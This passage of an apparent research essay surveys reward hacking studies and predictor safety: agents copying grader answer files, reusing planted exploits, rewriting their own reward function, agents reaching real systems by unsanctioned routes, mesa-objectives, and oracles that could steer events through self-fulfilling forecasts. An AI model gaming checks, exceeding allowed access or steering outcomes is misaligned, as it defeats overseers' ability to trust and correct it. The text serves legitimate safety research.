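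Extra attempts alone don't explain the small model's result. Given its 10,000 failures, its chance of success on one attempt is unlikely to be above about 0.03 percent. At that rate, it would need about 67 independent attempts to have a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and McKee-Reid and colleagues typically used runs of five or ten. But an honest answer could not earn a high reward in these tasks, so although the experiment shows what reflection can find, it doesn't measure how often a model would cheat if it could earn a high reward honestly.

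In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with honest solutions, such as cleaning data or searching logs. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader, and copied them. This took two steps instead of the roughly eight that the honest method would have taken. The model could tell that the file was useful by reading it, without needing a reward for using it.

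Exploits became much more common in sequences of five tasks or more. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself, and Thaman suggests that this made shortcuts more attractive. Restricting access to files and checking each step more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss of successful work. These measures close known routes, and a channel missing from the designers' causal model is harder to close this way.

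A model that remembers its earlier attempts can reuse an exploit it has found. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid exploits in text games so that they could detect automatically when a model used one. In one experiment, three models each played runs of ten word-guessing games with the answer hidden in a file, and remembered the earlier games in the run. They often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once they nearly always used it again. We would expect this if remembering what had worked in earlier games led the models to repeat it. The runs could also have differed from the start, if some happened to set the model on a line of reasoning that favoured cheating throughout. Deleting the first exploit from the model's memory and letting it play on would separate the two explanations.

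In the full set of games, Roth and colleagues found exploits in an average of 17.2 percent of runs across 12 models. Models used a planted bug in 34.8 percent of the relevant runs, but they wrote text into an opponent's prompt, the exploit that most clearly acts on something outside the model, in only 3.8 percent of runs. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate, but not to zero.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested whether models would abandon correct programs because of false feedback. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program failed both. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test and could revise its program. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they revised. On the unaltered problems, Claude improved with each round of revision.

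For most of the models, the most common failure was reinterpreting the problem so that the false test made sense. A conscientious programmer who trusted the tests might do the same, so this is weaker evidence of score-seeking than the term "reward hacking" suggests. It does show that feedback in context can make a model depart from behaviour that was initially correct.

The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also documents that agents under evaluation in 2026 reached real systems by unsanctioned routes.

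*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) describes a remedy that also works at run time. A model answers under flawed instructions, then criticises its answer and rewrites the instructions. The planted flaws initially misled models 50 to 70 percent of the time, and the procedure typically reduced the flaw in the instructions by more than 90 percent. In the machine room, this would help only if the model recognised that steadying the temperature was not what its instructions meant.

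All these exploits involved files, tests, prompts or other things the models could reach through text and tools. Finding the heat channel would take the same kind of search, but the model would also have to connect its workload with a pattern in noisy readings, which none of these experiments tested.

### Learned from rewards or from people

Training on outcomes could produce a general habit of searching without ever rewarding the use of a particular channel. It only has to reward trying something, looking at the result and trying again, which helps in many tasks. All four requirements of the feedback condition would then hold for the general habit, and the model could later apply it to channels that never appeared in training. If reward-based training does produce this habit, a predictor trained without such rewards should have less of it.

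Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models supports this account. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3 was later trained mostly on example answers and R1-Zero on reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning. Thaman cautions that the DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family.

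Chen and colleagues compared models before and after a known course of reinforcement learning. The number of hacking errors they identified rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in another. Part of the rise may have come from the trained models writing more correct programs that they could then abandon. But their success rates on the unaltered problems rose much less, from 30.0 to 46.4 percent and from 47.4 to 56.9 percent. When Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training, while still rewarding programs that passed the correct hidden tests, the error counts fell to 119 and 85. So training on outcomes can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to follow feedback, depending on what earns the reward.

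The other account is that prediction alone could produce run-time search. Many written records show people solving problems by trial and error. Programmers try a fix, run the test and try something else if it fails, and engineers change one setting at a time. To predict the next line of such a record, a model has to predict what a person would try after the last attempt failed. If someone connected the model to software that carries out each predicted command and adds the real result to the text, the model would be searching just by continuing the record as a person would, even though it was never rewarded for an outcome.

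Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that pretraining on human writing leads models to imitate human drives, but they don't test whether it also produces this kind of search. V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9 percent on harder versions of Thaman's tasks, so a model can use exploits without R1-Zero's heavy reinforcement learning. V3 had further training after pretraining, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

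The two sources are also hard to separate in current models. R1-Distill 8B, one of the models Chen and colleagues started from, had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned partly from outcomes. The internet now contains a lot of text by such models, so a new model could pick up their habits from ordinary pretraining. A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on text written before language models were widely used, give it tools, and compare how often it finds exploits with and without feedback in its context.

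The most likely explanation seems to be that imitation supplies some ability to search and that training on outcomes makes models use it more often and more effectively. Run-time search can then feed back into training, because reflection can find an exploit that random sampling would almost never produce, and training then makes that exploit more common. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on high-reward attempts that it had found by reflecting on earlier failures. In two of three runs, the resulting model occasionally rewrote its own reward function in a task it had never trained on. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. The runs were small, and the behaviour was very rare.

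Consequence-invariant training removes rewards for outcomes, but a predictor behind a causal cut could still learn problem-solving from the human examples in its data. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor explain text rather than imitate it, and they avoid starting from a pretrained language model because it might already have learned to imitate people. But they argue that an accurate predictor of this kind would still contain the information needed to predict text word by word. A scaffold could therefore query it for what a skilled engineer would type next, run that command, add the result to the query and repeat. The predictor would remain stateless and its answers could all be honest, but the scaffold would be carrying out the engineer's search.

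## Capabilities that appear without being selected for

Training can produce abilities and habits, such as habits of search learned from human text, without rewarding them. A causal cut does little to prevent this.

### Selection of and selection for

Evolutionary biology has a similar problem, because traits often spread without being useful. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of it if organisms with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, whatever the reason.

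Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober says there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only. *From Toys to Games* describes a toy he uses to explain the difference. Balls of various sizes and colours fall through four platforms, whose holes get narrower towards the base. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, although the holes sort by size.

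Suppose that more computation improves the forecast and also heats the machine room. Omitting the useful calculation raises the loss by 1. The heat lowers the variance of live readings from 4 to 1, but it can't change the readings in last year's log.

| Model | Loss on last year's log | Loss on live readings |
|---|---|---|
| Useful calculation, heat stays in the room | 4 | 1 |
| Useful calculation, heat piped outside | 4 | 4 |
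| Dummy operations that only produce heat | 5 | 2 |
| Neither calculation nor heat | 5 | 5 |

Training on the log selects for useful calculation, which produces heat as a side effect. An engineer who chose between whole models by comparing them on live readings would select for both the calculation and the heat. Geneticists separate linked traits by disabling one gene, then the other, then both, and the same method could separate the effects of calculation and heat.

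Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that a mindless process cannot select for one of two traits that always occur together. Sober agrees that both traits will spread, but says only one may be causing the success, and experiments can show which. Similarly, if every accurate model in a training run also runs hot, training will favor models with both traits, but accuracy may be the only one causing their success, which experiments can test.

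A by-product is a capability or tendency that training produces without selecting for it. It can be a side effect of a useful trait, just as a single gene can have two effects. A trait can also spread because it happens to be in a successful model. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it is near a useful gene on the same chromosome. Copying a model copies all its parameters, so engineers who choose a checkpoint for its accuracy also get its other traits.

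A trait can also spread by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Suppose an evolutionary search on archived readings starts with 50 models, one of which runs hot in a way that doesn't affect its score. Without mutation, all the models will eventually descend from one of the original 50. The hot model is as likely as any other to be that ancestor, so the trait has a 2 percent chance of spreading to every model.

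None of these cases refutes the "only if" in the feedback condition. A counterexample would be a model that survived because of what it did through the channel, even though those effects never reached anything that determines which models survive. This cannot happen because the training signal includes everything that determines survival, so the "only if" is close to true by definition. Sober similarly considers many models in evolutionary biology to be mathematical truths when stated carefully. Biologists can still use them to work out what would happen under different conditions.

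### Knowledge, ability and tendency

A model could exploit the heat only if it had learned that a constant load steadies the room, could vary its own load, and tended to do so when it helped.

Training on text directly rewards knowledge about the world, because a model that understands cooling units predicts engineering manuals better. A capable model could also infer things that its data never showed. For example, if it knows how depositors behave and that newspapers print forecasts, it could work out that forecasting a bank run might cause one. This inference alone gives it no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another.

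The model would also have to connect the general fact to its own situation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post with a human author's ideas and mostly GPT-4's wording, reports that larger language models often recognise that they are generating text. It suggests this happens because generated text drifts away from the human writing in the training data. One commenter is sceptical because training penalises claims to be a language model unless the data contain such claims. Another commenter has seen the same behaviour but can't share the outputs, so this evidence is anecdotal.

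Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), whom Bengio and colleagues cite, find that language models can detect noise and dropout applied to their activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, usually during training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used.

A model trained on fixed data can also learn to manage its own computation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at each word can use results from earlier words. Gradients flow back through these connections, so training shapes early computation to help with later predictions. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", for example, it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

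*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an attempt to remove this kind of credit by training transformers with stop-gradients. The experiment compared four of these modified transformers with four ordinary ones, at sizes between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The modification reduced accuracy only slightly at the smallest size and more at larger sizes. No figures were published, and the post warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

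This training rewards a model for preparing for later words, but not for choosing words that make later ones easier to predict. A commenter illustrates the difference with a model that predicts z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and the true z₁. Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and is otherwise hard to predict. Answering 0 for z₁ does not make z₂ easier to predict, because the second prediction uses the true z₁, not the model's answer.

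In the machine room, a model might learn from worked solutions to write at length before answering hard questions, which would let it vary k. It would still lack information about how this particular room responds to this computer, unless the data contained a log of that response or the model could experiment at run time.

Training on fixed data gives much less reason to expect a tendency to use the channel, because using it never lowers the loss on an archive. One possible source of such a tendency is imitation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a predictor trained without regard to consequences will still produce power-seeking text when it predicts people who seek power. That text would serve the goals of the people being predicted, not the predictor's own. Wei Dai lists the related risk that a model that cannot predict people exactly might approximate them with a human-like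 agent whose values are not human.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A tendency could also come from a goal inside the model. Researchers call a model that pursues its own objective a mesa-optimizer. That objective is the mesa-objective, and the base objective is the one training uses to select the model.

Wei Dai considers two candidate models, one that minimises its true error and one that minimises the error the grader records. They behave alike until tampering with the grader becomes possible. In Sober's terms, there is selection for accurate answers and selection of whichever goal happens to produce them. While the two models behave alike, they earn the same reward, so which goal a model ends up with depends on which one the network is more likely to represent.

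Evan Hubinger suggested that models with goals that extend beyond the current episode may be simpler. If an outer loop such as population-based training rewards such models, he classes that as a mistake in the objective the designers chose. If ordinary training produces them without rewarding the longer horizon, he classes it as a failure of inner alignment. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent would shorten such a model's horizon until its goals covered only the current episode.

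Hubinger answers that this misdescribes current reinforcement learning. Designers usually apply a discount factor at each step within an episode, so that later rewards count for less. Rewards after the episode ends don't count at all, so there is no discount factor between episodes for gradient descent to turn down. If the boundary is messy, as it is for a system acting in the real world, he thinks an agent would naturally continue the same discounting beyond it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a ten-step episode, a reward 12 steps ahead would then count for 28 percent of an immediate one, when it should count for nothing.

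Wei Dai says he was thinking of an oracle trained by supervised learning, which need not have steps within an episode. He also asks why designers couldn't set the discount factor within the episode to zero. He then concedes that a model's goals can go wrong in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve the general problem instead of blocking each failure separately.

In an offline run, where caring about later episodes doesn't reduce accuracy, simplicity may determine whether a model cares about them. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves the share of networks that follow it. If a rule that stops caring at the episode boundary took ten extra bits, models that followed it would be about a thousand times rarer than models that didn't. But Hubinger doesn't report any such measurement, and a predictor trained on unrelated questions may not need either kind of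 discounting rule.

Even a model that cares only about its current episode might act on the world. Ofer imagines an oracle that arranges for many copies of itself to run, almost all of them certain to get a perfect score. It doesn't care about the copies, but it reasons that running them makes it more likely to be one that gets a perfect score. Paul Christiano replies that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared then. The behaviour might still first appear after training.

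### Underspecified oracles

Rubi and Johannes, two researchers whom Hubinger mentored, make the general version of this argument. They consider an oracle trained on historical data in which its own predictions never affected the outcome. Many policies fit such data equally well and differ only once people start reading the predictions. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They consider this ideal, but they don't expect it to arise by default and know of no way to make it more likely.

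In one example, a forecast of either an 80 percent or a 30 percent chance of A would be accurate if published. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the first earns 0.68 on average and the second 0.58. An oracle that maximises its expected score would publish 80 percent, while one that reports its estimated probabilities would not favour either forecast. On historical data, where publication changes nothing, both oracles give the same forecasts.

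Here the safer policy is the simpler one. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one needs a further calculation to decide what to report. Since that calculation never improves the score in training, Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the policy without it. A general preference for simple models could therefore make an oracle more honest and also lead it to optimise for later episodes.

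Policies that optimise over more than one question can diverge further. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would have an incentive to stop people asking. Another might score its predictions in hindsight and, given the chance, act to make an earlier one come true. If the historical data offer no chance to do any of this, none of these policies loses accuracy in training.

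A group of oracles can also produce self-fulfilling forecasts, even if each one ignores its own influence. Suppose two newspapers use counterfactual oracles in the first bank example. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other's. If one publishes 50 percent and depositors react to the latest forecast, the other should predict 47.6 percent. The next forecasts are 44.6 and 41.0 percent, and the sequence settles at 10 percent, which is self-fulfilling. The pair therefore reaches the kind of forecast that the cut was meant to avoid, even though each oracle's cut works as designed.

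### Broad effects of narrow training

The arguments so far show that unrewarded tendencies are possible, but not how common they are. Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues that Bengio and colleagues cite, reports that narrow fine-tuning can make language models broadly misaligned.

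Two experiments described earlier fit this pattern. After McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on other tasks, it occasionally rewrote its own reward function. Chen and colleagues found more errors from following false feedback after reinforcement learning.

These results are relevant to offline training because fine-tuning can use examples fixed before the run. A model can apply a lesson from one setting in another even if the effects of its outputs never feed back into training. But the models in these experiments had already learned from human writing, and most had probably learned to follow instructions too, so fine-tuning may have strengthened existing tendencies. A predictor trained from the start to explain attributed statements might have fewer such tendencies.

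The results therefore make by-products a serious possibility for predictors, but they do not show how often by-products would occur. A more direct test would train predictors on fixed data that always understates one narrow kind of risk, such as warehouse fires. If the predictors' estimates of unrelated risks also fell, a narrow error would have produced a broad and consistent one. Whether this happens matters for the main argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

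### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to end in a dangerous predictor by accident. Their system has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a fixed limit. A limit of 0.1, for example, would allow a risk of 1 percent to rise to about 1.1 percent. Their bound is:

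probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors use bands of predictors with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors within any band.

Suppose 99 percent of trained predictors fall in a low-loss band, where one in 100 million random predictors is dangerous. The rest fall in a higher-loss band, where one in a million is dangerous, so R_shell is one in a million. If training can multiply the dangerous share in either band by at most 100, R_shell gives a bound of one in 10,000 on the share of trained predictors that are dangerous. Calculating a bound for each band and weighting it by the share of trained predictors there gives a tighter bound of about two in a million, because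 only 1 percent of trained predictors are in the more dangerous band.

The proof multiplies the shares by C_bad and averages over the bands, which takes only a few lines. How much protection the bound offers depends on whether the two factors are small, but the theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. If training turned every predictor in the higher band into a dangerous one, C_bad would be at least a million and the bound would be at least 1, so the theorem would still be true but would offer no protection.

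### Do dangerous errors have to be coordinated?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be:

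0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

This figure is so small because it assumes independence. Bengio and colleagues say that it only gives a sense of scale and that the theorem does not make this assumption. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it underestimate psychological harm in every conversation. R_shell is then at least one in a million, however many turns the harm requires. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so we should expect errors with a common cause.

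The appendix to the paper allows for this problem. In its simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, a fraction m/d of the squared error lies in the harmful dimensions, and the predictor counts as dangerous if the fraction reaches some higher value v. The share of dangerous predictors is at most:

exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), where b = m/d

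With d = 1,000,000, m = 10,000 and v = 0.02, this limit is about 10^−850. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, one percent of dimensions still matters, but the limit rises to 14 percent. Bengio and colleagues take d to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is extremely large, but say it may be smaller if errors vary more in some directions than in others. They also say the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which many predictors with similar loss differ. The crucial number is therefore how many independent ways a network's errors can vary, which may be smaller than the number of possible questions.

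If Hubinger is right about simplicity, R_shell could also be large because many low-loss networks represent a dangerous goal by default. R_shell counts predictors before training, so such a goal would raise it even if training did not favour that goal. R_shell is hard to measure because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest exploring the low-loss bands with sampling methods from statistical physics. They note that finding many dangerous predictors there would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

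The argument also leaves out harms that need only one ordinary mistake. For example, a single answer that helped someone build a weapon might do enormous damage. Bengio and colleagues restrict the bound to harms that need many errors or very large ones, and exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

A predictor could seemingly steer events through self-fulfilling forecasts without making any errors, since each forecast is accurate once published. The design therefore asks the predictor what would happen if the system released each possible forecast. The correct answers don't depend on which forecast anyone prefers. The scaffold then chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria, so any steering comes from the scaffold and not from the predictor.

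### Can training favour danger by accident?

Rarity alone offers little protection against a training method that searches for the rare thing. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio uses Go to illustrate how rare goal-directed predictors are. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Yet Go programs routinely learn to win because their training rewards winning. The safety argument therefore depends on training that gives no comparable reward for danger. The ban on favouring a predictor for its consequences is meant to ensure this.

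If training doesn't directly reward danger, the share of dangerous models can grow only through accidental correlations. Bengio and colleagues describe these as correlations between danger and the features that training responds to, such as gradients, remaining errors and the curvature of the loss. They expect the increase to depend on the complexity of the particular harm, not on the vast number of possible questions. They also propose testing whether these features predict which models, among those with similar loss, belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

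Narrow fine-tuning gives a reason to take such correlations seriously. If training on one kind of example changes behaviour in unrelated settings, many errors can change together even though nobody rewarded the combination. In the example of the shared flaw, training would have to make the flaw 10,000 times more common for it to appear in one predictor in 100. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the factor of almost 10^20,000 needed if all the errors were independent. Persistence through smaller updates could favour a side channel in online learning, but it requires readings that the model can influence, so it should not add to C_bad in an offline run.

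Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, their predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior. If deploying that posterior behind the guardrail keeps the added risk within the limit, deploying the trained predictor will eventually do so as well. This argument does not depend on C_bad, but it describes the end of an idealised training process, and a real run stops before then.

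Both arguments concern only the effects of released answers, so, like the ban, they don't cover heat in the machine room. Models that steady the room are also not rare. If k starts at a random value between 0 and 1 and training on archived readings doesn't change it, half of trained models will have a k above 0.5.
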